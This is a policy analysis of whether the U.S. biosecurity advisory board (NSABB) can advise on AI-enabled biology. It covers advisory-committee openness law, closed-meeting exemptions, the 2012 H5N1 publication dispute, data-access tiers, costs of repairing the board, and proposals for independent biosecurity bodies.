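Advice on AI would age in similar ways. A list of models that need strict access controls would be out of date as soon as a company released a stronger model, and so would a finding that novices get little help from today's models. A threshold based on a test score could become useless once most ordinary models passed the test. A threshold described in words, such as whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, would stay meaningful longer, though evaluators might need new tests to tell whether a model had reached it.

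Recommended procedures should last longer because they do not depend on which company has the best model. The board could recommend that evaluators always compare people who use a model with people who do not, and test the model with and without its safeguards. It could also say who should approve the release of a sensitive dataset and what records they should keep.

Advice that sets triggers for review would also stay useful over time. For example, the board could recommend a new assessment whenever a federally funded team trains a model on measurements of how mutations help a pandemic virus spread. The National Academies' if-then strategy works this way. Officials would not have to predict when such a model will appear, but someone would have to notice it.

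Even with lasting advice, such as the principle that benefits must justify risks, officials still have to decide whether a particular model's benefits do so, using evidence that may be a few weeks old. The board recognised this problem in 2016, when it recommended an adaptive policy that officials would revise as they learned more. One member, Patrick Fitch, proposed that the government collect information on the decisions universities' review committees made and the difficulties they faced, partly so that different committees would treat the same research alike. Collecting developers' test results and reports of failed safeguards could serve the same purpose for AI.

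That evidence will matter only if somebody reads it and revises the rules often enough. The 2026 policy requires OSTP to review the policy at least every four years, an interval longer than any gap between the board's meetings. That is far too slow for deciding which AI models need special precautions, though it may be often enough for the duties of a university review committee.

Much of the AI charge asks for more durable advice, including criteria for publication, methods of testing and ways of checking customers. If the board had worked at the pace of its gain-of-function review, it would have reported on these in June 2026, and most of its recommendations would probably still be useful. But any judgement about which models were dangerous would have used evidence from before that June, and Anthropic alone assessed two more versions of Mythos by the end of November.

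## Can an advisory board that must meet in public handle dangerous information?

To judge the newest models, the board would need developers' unpublished test results, and some of those results could help an attacker. But Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 so that the public could watch outside advisers at work. Officials may close a meeting only for reasons listed in law, and none of those reasons was written for information that is dangerous but unclassified.

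### What the public is entitled to see

The United States Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) lets anyone attend an advisory committee's meeting or send it a written statement, unless the head of the agency closes the meeting. The agency must announce meetings in advance and keep detailed minutes. It must also let people inspect the papers the committee wrote or received, including drafts. The exceptions for papers come from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a general right to government records.

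The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) normally requires the agency to publish a notice at least seven days before a meeting, giving its purpose and a summary of the agenda. The chair has 90 days after the meeting to certify the minutes. NSABB minutes show that the chair certified those of the February 2022 meeting after 88 days.

Agencies used to have to give 15 days' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. The General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, shortened the period in December 2025 as part of the president's deregulation programme, according to its *Federal Management Regulation* (2025). Under the new rule, NIH would not have had to justify the short notice it gave for the meeting on the AI charge. The change helps a board that needs to move quickly, but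 it gives outside scientists less time to prepare comments.

FACA also requires a fairly balanced membership, the rule at issue in the vaccine committee case. Balance matters even more in closed meetings, because there is no audience to raise objections the members have missed. Under the regulations, agencies should consider whom the advice might affect and search widely for members. For a question about releasing a model, that could mean including vaccine researchers who want to use it and specialists who study its misuse.

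Much of a committee's work can still happen in private. Members may meet privately to gather information or analyse facts if they do not deliberate, and a working group that reports only to its parent committee does not have to hold open meetings. A company could therefore have shown its test results privately to the board's 2025 working group on in silico research. But its slides could then have become public, because under the charter on NIH's page, the records of working groups and the full board are available to the public unless a FOIA exemption applies.

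### How officials close a meeting

The Designated Federal Officer asks the Secretary of Health and Human Services to close all or part of a meeting and names the legal exemption. If the Secretary agrees, the department must put the decision and its reasons in writing, and anyone may ask for a copy. The exemptions come from the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, now part of the United States Code. Of its ten exemptions, four are the most relevant to AI-enabled biology:

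- Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects from disclosure.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person or company.
- Exemption 9(B) covers information whose early release would probably frustrate a proposed government action.

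The exemptions allow officials to close a meeting but do not require it, so they can hold an open one if they think the public interest calls for it. When a meeting is closed, the agency must still announce it and say which exemption applies, and the committee must keep minutes and publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. The biosecurity board's charter requires that summary to include the board's recommendations. The Sunshine Act does not authorize officials to withhold information from Congress.

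Documents need their own legal protection. FOIA has exemptions for classified material, information that other statutes protect, and trade secrets and confidential business information. The *Statutory Appendix* to a Supreme Court filing reproduces the last two exemptions. But FOIA has no exemption worded like 9(B). The department could lawfully close a meeting under 9(B) and still have to release a paper that members discussed there, unless a FOIA exemption covered the paper.

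The law offers the least protection for hazardous information that is neither classified nor commercial. Suppose university scientists retrain a public model and learn which changes to a virus the model now predicts most accurately. The government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so it may be unable to classify the university's results. If the scientists have no business interest in the results, Exemption 4 probably wouldn't cover them either.

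Exemption 9(B) might apply if NIH were considering whether to restrict the retrained model, because publishing the results could defeat the restriction. *Meetings of the National Biodefense Science Board* (Department of Health and Human Services, 2012) records that the department used this exemption to close a session of that board, a separate panel on preparedness. However, 9(B) no longer applies once an agency has disclosed the content or nature of its proposed action. NIH must announce the purpose of every meeting, so a challenger could argue that the announcement had ended the protection.

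Congress could remove the doubt by passing a statute that protects defined kinds of hazardous biological detail, so that Exemption 3 would apply. To protect documents as well, the statute would have to refer explicitly to FOIA's own exemption for such laws.

A security clearance lets a member see classified material that the work requires, but it gives no right to a company's secrets. The board's 2024 charter does not mention clearances. The intelligence and defence agencies' representatives on the board probably have them, but these representatives cannot vote. If only two of the five voting members held clearances, the other three would have to vote without seeing the classified evidence.

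### What would be sensitive in advice on AI

The same test of an AI model can produce both harmless and dangerous information. It is useful for the public to know that a model answers virology questions better than most specialists, although an attacker could also use that result to choose a model. The model's answers may be much more dangerous, because some could work as instructions. The board would usually need the overall result and an account of how the testers reached it, but rarely the answers.

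If a company hosts a model, a weakness in its safeguards is sensitive only until the company fixes it. Security researchers commonly report a software flaw to the developer first and publish it after the fix, and the board could handle flaws in hosted models the same way. But a developer cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a method for removing the model's safeguards could remain dangerous for as long as people use those copies.

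Companies also have secrets that pose little danger to the public. They may not want competitors to know when a new model will be ready, what it cost to train or how they vet customers. Biological datasets often have little commercial value but could be misused. Exemption 4 was written for commercial secrets, so it protects a company's release plans more clearly than a university's measurements of a dangerous virus.

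### The bird flu papers

The board has handled dangerous information before. In 2011 it received two H5N1 papers, one by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin. Both described mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how influenza might spread between people. The board at first wanted the journals to leave out the details that would let someone else make the virus.

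The authors revised their papers after a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, and the board reconsidered them in closed session that March. According to NSABB, members read the full manuscripts and questioned the authors. They were also to consider unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and officials arranged a classified briefing. The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after further changes.

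The 18 voters disagreed about whether the mutations in Fouchier's paper produced a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The majority thought they did not appear to, while the minority thought they did and that someone could soon misuse the information. The board published both views and the vote without printing the mutations, so outsiders could follow much of a debate held in private.

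They could not check all of it. The board also cited new evidence of the value of tracking such mutations as a reason for its reversal, but did not elaborate, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Two weeks after the meeting, a letter leaked in which board member Michael Osterholm accused federal officials of planning the session to produce the reversal. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) covered the letter and disclosed that Osterholm directed the centre that published the news service.

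Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, rejected the accusation point by point. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that she said some of the accuser's claims rested on misunderstandings and that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. People who had not heard the presentations had little basis for deciding who was right. NIH had also paid for the research, as its director acknowledged in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), which gave sceptics another reason to wonder whether it had slanted the agenda.

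By then it was also late to restrict the information. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Richard Ebright said that much of it was already public and that the rest would probably leak. The board had no good way to share the full details only with health officials who could use them. Members on both sides of the vote called for a system to do this, and the board warned that many of the obstacles were legal. It also repeated its earlier advice that scientists should look for these problems long before they have a manuscript.

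A model developer can use the structured access mentioned in the AI charge, an option the flu researchers lacked. The developer can host the model so that users never receive the weights, whereas anyone who receives a full paper can copy it.

### Should a genome model's weights be public?

Suppose a university and a company have trained a model on the genomes of many organisms, partly with an NIH grant. The university wants to publish the weights, but the company is worried by the results of its private tests. NIH asks the board what to do. The board could divide the evidence as follows, although the legal grounds are judgements that officials would have to defend.

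| Evidence | Where to discuss it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of release, likely users and the cost of restricting access | Open session | No secret information needed |
| General kinds of training data and the design of the tests | Open session | A general description gives an attacker little help |
| Company's detailed test results and security arrangements | Closed session | Exemption 4, if they are confidential business information |
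| Intelligence about people seeking such tools | Closed session, with cleared members only | Exemption 1 |
| University's results on restoring abilities removed in training | Closed session, if officials can justify it | Possibly Exemption 9(B) |
| Dangerous sequences, working instructions for removing safeguards, and the weights themselves | Not at all | The board can reach a decision without them |

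NIH would have to sort this evidence before the meeting, because the public notice must state which parts of the meeting will be closed and why. In the open session, vaccine researchers could explain what they would do with the weights and whether a hosted version would be enough. Other scientists could criticise the test design, for example if the company had compared its model with an outdated tool, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

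The closed session could then concentrate on how often the model's predictions held up in a harmless laboratory test and how much they improved after retraining. The members would not need a list of the correct predictions. They would also have a practical reason not to ask for one, because the regulations require the minutes of even a closed meeting to include copies of the reports and other materials the committee received. Every dangerous file given to the board would therefore become a government record that officials had to store safely and, if somebody requested it, defend from disclosure under FOIA.

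Someone still has to check that the summary is accurate. Two members could inspect the underlying results at the company's office as preparatory work, then tell the full board in the closed session whether the summary was fair. Those two members would need to understand machine learning.

The charter makes the board's votes on recommendations public unless the meeting is closed, so the members could return to open session to vote. Suppose they recommended by four votes to one that the university host the model instead of releasing it. The majority could explain that retraining had restored more of the missing abilities than they would accept, without publishing the figures or the method. The dissenting member could explain why the vaccine benefits seemed more important.

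If the board instead recommended release, NIH could publish much of the university's evidence along with the weights. Restricting the model would keep that evidence secret, and the scientists who lost access would have the least information for challenging the decision. The board should therefore set a date for reviewing any restriction, so that the evidence doesn't stay secret just because nobody has reconsidered the decision.

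### The costs of secrecy and of openness

In *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, argued for more openness about dangerous pathogen research. GAO examined how the health department reviews the risks of pathogen studies that it funds or conducts, and found that the department's agencies shared information with other parts of the government that they did not share with the public. NIH officials, for instance, told GAO that the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by the older dual-use policies.

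GAO recommended that the department regularly publish the number of higher-risk projects, the results of its reviews and the steps taken to reduce risk. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised to be open about such research once a new policy was in place. CDC officials supported publishing general information but said that agencies should take account of security risks and proprietary information, which GAO accepted.

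GAO's claim that openness would increase public trust is plausible, but GAO based it on general standards for good oversight and did not measure trust. A stronger reason for openness is that outsiders can find mistakes. Tests of AI models are new and easy to design badly, and a flawed test that only a few people have seen may go uncorrected. The split vote on Fouchier's paper shows that experts who have seen the same evidence can disagree about whether it describes a dangerous virus. Consulting more virologists might have helped settle the question, but it would have meant showing the details to more people.

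The department already publishes some of the kind of information GAO wants. According to GAO, NIH had referred four projects for the department's special review of enhanced pandemic pathogens by July 2025. Three went ahead after changes or removals made them acceptable for department funding, and the department did not fund the fourth. A government website describes in general terms how reviewers considered the risks. The biosecurity board could publish a similar record of how many AI models it had considered, what it recommended and which kinds of safeguards it thought inadequate.

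Companies' concerns about confidentiality may be harder to satisfy than the public's demand for openness. The board cannot compel a developer to share test results, and a cautious lawyer may advise against sharing them if officials or a judge could later order their release. Exemption 4 reduces that risk but does not remove it. The company might send a reassuring summary instead, and the board would then have very little evidence to discuss, even if the whole discussion were public. Some bodies outside FACA can offer more privacy, which is part of their appeal.

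But confidentiality can also protect a company from embarrassment. A developer has a reason to call a failed safety test a business secret, and officials who want its cooperation have a reason to agree. NIH could reduce this problem by asking for a public version of every confidential submission, with an explanation of each kind of information left out. The board could then refuse to rely on a result if the company would not say what type of test produced it.

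This approach would suit the AI charge fairly well, because the board could discuss general methods in public. It would need secrecy mainly to assess particular models and learn how safeguards had failed.

### Deciding before the information exists

Earlier decisions would reduce the need for secret meetings about finished models. This was a common theme at the April 2025 workshop on publishing computational biology, which had 250 participants. According to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), many of them stressed that release is instantly global and permanent, and many wanted scientists to assess risks well before publication.

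Participants favoured sorting research into tiers, so that most work could proceed openly while riskier work received more scrutiny. Several suggested combining editorial review, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and selective access, reasoning that many small obstacles might deter misuse even if each was imperfect. They also acknowledged that open publication lets other scientists check results and develop defences, and that restrictions could slow both.

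A majority of participants suggested an authoritative working group develop a framework for information hazards. NIH had already given the board much the same task.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose starting with the data used to train models. They divide biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Main kind of data | Proposed access |
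|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Unrestricted, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access with records of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited users |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in virus families likely to infect people | Approval for each use |
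| 4 | Changes that make potential human pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural forms | Screening in advance and the strictest security |

Scientists working with the most sensitive data would send their code to a secure computing facility instead of downloading the data. Staff would check the results before releasing them, and the facility would keep the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Bloomfield and colleagues would apply these controls only to newly created data and would lift them for pathogens causing a major outbreak, when rapid sharing could save lives.

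Some evidence suggests that such controls would limit what models can do. Evo 2 and another large biological model, ESM3, performed worse on virus-related tasks when their developers excluded certain viral data from training. Retraining Evo 2 on viruses that infect people made it better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, without laboratory measurements of what each mutation does. If models can learn to predict dangerous traits from widely available sequences, restricting the measurements will achieve less, and the levels will need revision.

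The controls could also be expensive and slow. Small laboratories would need help to pay for secure computing, and NIH committees that handle requests for human genetic data can already take months. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. They would have a new, independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules, partly because they think NIH is too close to the scientists it funds.

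Whoever wrote the rules could debate most of them in public. Scientists would classify a project before collecting any data, so reviewers would discuss a category of experiment before there were any dangerous results to hide. Bloomfield and colleagues published their own categories, which suggests that a discussion can be useful without including instructions for causing harm.

Data controls could also change the decision about the genome model, because publishing the weights would be less risky if outsiders could not obtain the data needed to restore its missing abilities. But the proposal would not restrict data that is already public, so the board would still have to find out, perhaps in a closed session, how much an outsider could do with that data.

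## Could the existing board be repaired?

The board would need suitable members, some staff and an officer willing to call a meeting before it could hold any closed session. The health secretary and NIH could arrange all of this under existing law, but Congress would have to act to make the changes hard to undo.

### Who could change what

The table groups the main repairs by who could make them. Its costs are rough calculations from the 2024 charter's estimates, which work out to about $5,900 a year for each of 25 members and $218,000 for a full-time staff member.

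| Step | Who could take it | Legal basis | Rough yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint five machine-learning specialists | Secretary | Power to choose voting members from "other fields" | $29,000, within the current estimate |
| Give the Commerce Department a non-voting seat | Secretary | Power to add other departments | Almost nothing |
| Renew the charter and add computing to its list of fields | Secretary | FACA's two-year renewal | Staff time |
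| Rewrite the AI charge or ask new questions | Secretary or NIH | Existing mandate | Staff time |
| Assign two full-time staff | NIH | NIH's duty to support the board | $392,000 more than now |
| Fix three meeting dates a year in advance | NIH | Officer's power to call meetings | Within the current estimate |
| Require yearly reports and government replies | Congress | Amendment to the board's statute | Perhaps half a staff post, $109,000 |
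| Let a majority of members call a meeting | Congress | Exception to FACA | About $49,000 per extra meeting |
| Move the board out of NIH | Congress | Amendment to the board's statute | Similar running costs, plus the move |

The charter limits the board to 25 voting members, but the Secretary can amend the charter, and FindLaw's copy of the statute sets no maximum. He doesn't need to raise the limit now, because 20 seats are empty. He could appoint five machine-learning specialists and still have 15 places for virologists and others.

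Renewing a charter is routine. In June 2026, the Food and Drug Administration, which is in the same department as the biosecurity board, renewed its Science Board for two years on a budget of $97,121 a year, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Science Board Gets Another Routine Extension* (2026).

Widening the board's scope would be harder. The Secretary could restore the broader wording of the 2016 charter, but lawyers could disagree about whether a charter can add to the duties Congress has since given the board. Some could argue that it can, because Congress listed what the board must do without forbidding anything else. Congress would have to amend the statute to settle the question.

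A new charge could be narrower than the old one. In August 2026 NIH published a draft biosafety policy that would extend its rules on genetically engineered material to all biohazards (NIH, 2026). NIH could ask the board how a university's biosafety committee should judge an organism that an AI model designed and whose behaviour nobody has yet observed. NIH held six regional listening sessions before writing the draft and took public comments on the text until 19 October, but its own staff still have to choose between the many opinions it received. A board could debate the question in public and give reasons for its answer.

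NIH could help most by providing staff. Two full-time posts would be half the number in the 2012 charter but ten times the present estimate. The staff could find evidence and write drafts for the members between meetings.

Moving the board out of NIH would take an act of Congress, because the statute has the Secretary establish it "acting through the Director of NIH". Placing it elsewhere in the health department would separate it from NIH's grants, but the same Secretary would still choose its members. Letting members call their own meetings would also take a new law, since FACA gives that power to a government officer. The Secretary could promise in the charter that the officer will call a meeting whenever most members want one, but the members could do little if the officer refused.

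Such amendments can be small. Congress last changed the board's legal basis in December 2022, in one section of a huge spending law, as a statutory note on CustomsMobile shows.

### Few people have proposed repairing the board

Few published proposals would give the board AI experts or a wider remit. There are good reasons to add the experts. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, a 2024 article, criticizes studies of AI's biological risks for not always drawing on real specialists in computer science. But most people who have made detailed proposals would give the work to someone else.

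In *Policy Options for AIxBio* (January 2024), the staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created to study biotechnology and defence, suggested an independent group under NIST to assess the risks of AI models. They said the group would need experts who understand both biotechnology and computer science, and would have to work quickly enough not to stifle innovation.

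That April, the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University supported the idea. In *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) asked for well-resourced staff and for quick checks on most tools, with stricter checks on those that make pandemic pathogens easier to build. They mentioned the board only as a past contributor to guidance on publishing risky research, and thought publication was too late a stage to rely on.

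Both documents came out before the board was given its AI charge, so neither could have addressed it. By December 2025 the board had held the charge for a year, but Pannu (2025) still recommended to Congress that CAISI define which biological models pose risks to society, that OSTP design controls on biological data, and that NIH's biosafety reform cover the use of AI.

Legislators have also looked beyond the board. Of the bills described in a November 2026 Congressional Research Service briefing, S. 4069 would have NIST set standards for biological datasets, S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and S. 4363 concerns the next national assessment of biological threats. All three will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027. The briefing's options for the next Congress do not include the board.

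The closest thing to a proposal from a former member is *Trust, but Verify* (Snyder, Wentzel and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Gerald Parker, who chaired the board before Levinson. It calls for laboratories to be able to ask the government for advice about unfamiliar risks, with legal protection if they follow it. Under its original charter, the board was meant to give similar advice on request to institutions planning new or complex dual-use experiments. Officials asked it about only a handful of projects, each time after the scientists had finished the work, and removed the role from the charter in 2012 after the bird flu dispute. *Trust, but Verify* would give the role to a central office with its own experts.

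This lack of interest is weak evidence against repair. Several of these proposals were written for Congress, which can create new programmes, while the easiest repairs need only the Secretary's signature. NIH itself took the biggest step towards adding AI expertise when it put computer scientists on the 2025 working group.

### A standing AI subcommittee

A permanent subcommittee would make better use of such people than a new working group for each charge. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on openly released AI models, cites a similar arrangement at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose Scientific Advisory Board regularly assesses advances in chemistry that could affect compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

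Suppose the subcommittee had nine members. Five would also sit on the full board: two machine-learning specialists, a specialist in attacking safeguards, a virologist and a biosafety officer. The other four would come from outside, as the charter allows. At least four of the nine would hold security clearances. Clearances and ethics checks can take months, so NIH would complete them before the subcommittee received any questions.

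A question about whether to release one model's weights might then go as follows:

- Day 1: NIH sends the question and sets a date for an online meeting of the full board.
- Days 2 to 40: The subcommittee questions the developers, examines their test results and writes a draft.
- Day 41: The full board receives the draft.
- Day 55: The full board debates the draft, changes it if necessary and votes.
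- Day 60: NIH publishes the board's advice, leaving out anything the law protects.
- Day 90: The government publishes a reply explaining which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others.

Sixty days is a little less than the average interval between Anthropic's 2026 assessments of its Mythos models. It is also realistic for a narrow question, since the board gave its first answer on the bird flu papers within a few months, without a standing group.

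The timetable follows the charter's rule that subcommittees report only through the full board, a step that adds about two weeks. The full board could still weaken a technical finding, but the five members who sit on both the subcommittee and the board could defend the draft, and NIH could publish the draft beside the final version so readers could see what changed.

Classified evidence is harder to handle. The cleared members could give the others an unclassified conclusion, if the intelligence agencies agreed to release one, but the others would have to accept it without seeing the evidence.

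Congress could avoid both problems by letting the subcommittee report directly to officials, but the subcommittee would then probably lose its freedom to meet in private. Keeping that privacy is worth a two-week delay for a group that handles companies' unpublished test results.

A bigger weakness in the timetable is that the Designated Federal Officer must call or approve the subcommittee's meetings as well as the board's, so an officer who did nothing could stop the process on day 2. The Secretary could promise a reply from the health department but could not commit OSTP or Commerce to one. Congress could require replies from all three.

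A sister committee, the National Biodefense Science Board, already has some of these features. According to ASPR, it sends its findings to committees of Congress as well as the health department, and its members commit to at least two public meetings a year. If the biosecurity board also reported to Congress, it would have an audience outside the agency that runs it.

The repaired board would cost about $583,000 a year with two full-time staff and its present running costs. As part of its recommendation to fund CAISI, NTI (2025) proposes that Congress give NIST at least $8 million a year. This comparison makes the board look like better value than it is, because CAISI can test models itself, while the subcommittee would mostly read other people's results.

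### Would the repairs last?

The main argument for repairing the board is that it already exists. Congress would not have to create it, and the Secretary cannot abolish it. On 1 September 2026 NIH listed 11 government representatives on the board, from bodies including the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the State Department and OSTP. A new panel would need time to build such a network. The board also already has a charge on AI, though that charge needs rewriting.

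The board has also influenced policy. In *Statement for the Record* (Parker, 2024), submitted to a Senate hearing, Parker counted 12 board reports since 2006 and said that three of them had informed the main policies on risky research. He chaired the board at the time but was speaking for himself, and the policies support his claim.

The main objection is that a later secretary could undo an earlier secretary's repairs by replacing the machine-learning specialists, removing computing from the charter or withdrawing the charge. A repair written into the charter would also need renewing every two years. The on-call advisory role, for example, lasted only about eight years.

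Neglect could also undo the repairs without anyone deciding to reverse them. NSCEB's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* found that many agencies responsible for parts of biosecurity and biosafety see the work as peripheral to their main missions and lack the incentive to deal with it. If NIH were short of money, two posts supporting an advisory board would be easy to cut.

Some critics have concluded that the board needs replacing. *H5N1*, a 2014 article on the bird flu dispute, proposed a presidential commission set up by executive order. A later president could cancel that order, so the commission would be no safer than a repaired board. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues more broadly that the country's biosecurity system is structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat. Repairing the board would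 not change that, because advisers do not run surveillance or respond to outbreaks.

The objection is strongest against repairs that take years to produce results. If a secretary appointed the specialists and they published a good method for testing biological models within a year, journals, developers and other governments would still have the method even if a later secretary dismissed the specialists. Regular 60-day reviews are more vulnerable because they are useful only while officials keep sending questions and answering the replies.

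Congress could protect that system, but a general duty would not be enough, since the statute already requires the board to provide advice and the AI charge still went unanswered. An amendment would work better if it named a date and a recipient, for example by requiring a report on AI to two congressional committees every March and a government reply by June. Officials could still miss those dates, but the committees would know which officials to call to a hearing.

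## Would an independent biosecurity body do better?

A future health secretary would find it harder to neglect a separate body created by Congress, with its own staff and budget, than a repaired board inside NIH. Three designs are detailed enough to judge: a board with power over federal grants, an agency that would regulate risky biology regardless of who funds it, and the independent review body that the 2026 policy requires agencies to create. Their designers were thinking mainly of experiments on pathogens, and none set out to create an adviser on AI.

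### A board with power over grants

Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky introduced the Risky Research Review Act in July 2024. It would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, and no federal agency could fund high-risk life-science research without its approval. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Risky Research Review Act* (2024), a report on the bill, contains the text that the committee approved by eight votes to one that September. The president would appoint nine members:

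- an executive director, who would be a distinguished life scientist, work full-time and chair the meetings
- five other life scientists
- two national security experts
- one biosafety expert

Nobody who had been a federal employee in the previous three years could serve, which might exclude recent members of the biosecurity board because they count as special government employees. Members could serve up to two four-year terms, and all would receive security clearances. The Senate would have to confirm the executive director. The text is less clear about the other eight members, but the Congressional Budget Office read it as requiring confirmation for all nine.

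A university that wanted NIH money to study how bird flu could spread more easily between mammals would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether the research was high-risk. NIH would check the answer and forward the proposal to the nine members, who would have 120 days to vote on whether NIH could fund the work. They could also set minimum safety and security measures for the laboratory. The bill lists eleven factors for them to weigh, including the information risks of the research and whether a safer method could bring the same benefits. NIH could ask for a meeting to discuss the decision but could not overrule it.

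The bill does not mention AI, but the members could probably bring some AI projects under review. The bill's definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics, and its definition of dual use research of concern covers work likely to produce knowledge or technologies that someone could misuse. A federally funded model that predicts dangerous mutations in a listed virus might qualify. The members would have the final say on what the definitions mean and could add categories of research by majority vote. They could therefore review computational projects that the 2026 policy does not cover, but not a model that a company funded with its own money.

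An independent body might struggle to judge AI-enabled biology projects. None of its nine seats is for an AI specialist, and each of its staff, who could number up to 25, would need expertise in the life sciences or national security. Someone who tests AI safeguards by attacking them might qualify as a security expert, but someone who is good at designing model evaluations might not. The members could bring in the missing expertise by setting up a panel of outside experts, which the bill allows.

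Congress has not passed the bill. Its sponsor reintroduced it as S. 854 on 5 March 2025, with one Democratic co-sponsor, according to FYI's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025*. Herrin reports in *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills* that the committee approved it again on 30 July, by 11 votes to 2, and that there is a companion bill in the House. S. 854 reached the Senate's calendar on 17 September 2025, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, and another tracker, Modern Action, still listed it as awaiting Senate floor action in August 2026. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

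### An agency for all risky biology

*Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) calls for a new federal agency to oversee the safety, security and ethics of life-science research. Gerald Parker and four colleagues proposed the agency in January 2025, the month the health department replaced him as chair of the biosecurity board. The group included Robert Kadlec, who had run the department's preparedness office, and Gerald Epstein, a former White House biosecurity official.

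The authority would have several jobs:

- It would decide whether scientists could carry out experiments that might create more dangerous pandemic pathogens. Universities could review other dual-use research themselves, and the authority would overrule them only for an egregious mistake.
- It would take over the Federal Select Agent Program, register high-risk laboratories and require DNA suppliers to check their orders and customers.
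- It would answer laboratories' questions about safety and compliance, with the legal protection that *Trust, but Verify* also proposed.
- A separate incident board would collect reports of accidents and near misses, which officials could not normally use to punish anyone.
- It would pay for research on laboratory safety and for training.

The rules would cover all such research in the United States, including privately funded work. Parker had explained why this was needed in his Senate testimony the year before. Under the 2024 policy, universities with federal grants only had to attest that they applied the same internal controls to research with other funding. Compliance was voluntary for institutions with no federal life-science funding, and only Congress could extend the government's authority to them.

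The authority would report directly to the president, who could remove its director only for cause. That protection might not survive a legal challenge. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in this way. Snyder and colleagues accept that Congress might put the authority inside an existing department instead. They point out that the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration have a good deal of operational independence even though they belong to departments.

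Under the proposal, the authority would monitor how people might use AI to develop biological threats, consulting several departments and what is now CAISI. It would also study whether its definitions of risky research should cover some uses of AI, and report to Congress and the White House. It could also fund research on safeguards for biological design tools. Snyder and colleagues were particularly concerned that these tools could redesign toxins or pathogens to get past the checks on DNA orders.

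None of these tasks would let the authority control the release of a model. If a company planned to publish the weights of a model that was good at disguising toxins, the authority could tighten the rules for DNA suppliers but would need new powers to stop the publication. The authority would still be the only one of the three bodies with a stated duty to track developments in AI.

The authority would also take over the biosecurity board rather than replace it, and would keep the board's charter up to date, so the board would no longer depend on NIH to call a meeting. But Snyder and colleagues don't mention computing when they list the kinds of expert the authority would need, which range from biologists and security specialists to ethicists and social scientists. Officials who used that list to revise the board's charter would leave the same gap in computing expertise that exists now.

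The proposal would also protect dangerous information that is neither classified nor commercially confidential. If the authority withheld details of a pandemic pathogen project from the public for safety or security reasons, FOIA would not require their release. Congress could similarly protect AI test results.

### The review body due in October 2026

The White House could order the creation of the independent review body without Congress. In the 2026 policy, the U.S. government told its funding agencies to establish the body within 90 days, or by 18 October. It is unclear whether they did. There is no known announcement of the body's creation, host agency or members, though agencies could have set it up without publicity. The policy requires the body to provide its members' names but does not require it to make them public.

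A missed deadline would leave laboratories waiting longer for funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The president suspended that funding in 2025, and the suspension stays in force until the review body exists and agencies have issued their guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027.

The body will have a narrow job. If a proposal might involve dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientists and their university must write a full assessment of its risks and benefits and a plan for keeping the work within the rules. The body should then make a recommendation within 90 days if feasible, or within 30 days in urgent cases. The funding agency makes the final decision.

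Each year, the body may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations, in which scientists declare that their proposals do not raise these concerns. This could correct a weakness in the health department's earlier reviews, which depended on agencies to refer proposals. Parker counted only three referrals between 2017 and 2019. Snyder and colleagues cite a survey in which 53 of 368 biosafety and biosecurity professionals at federally funded institutions, or 14%, said their workplace did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. They think the figure is probably too high, because several respondents may have worked at the same institution and some may have misunderstood the definition. Even so, agencies probably missed some projects. Random audits would find more of them, but the policy does not require any.

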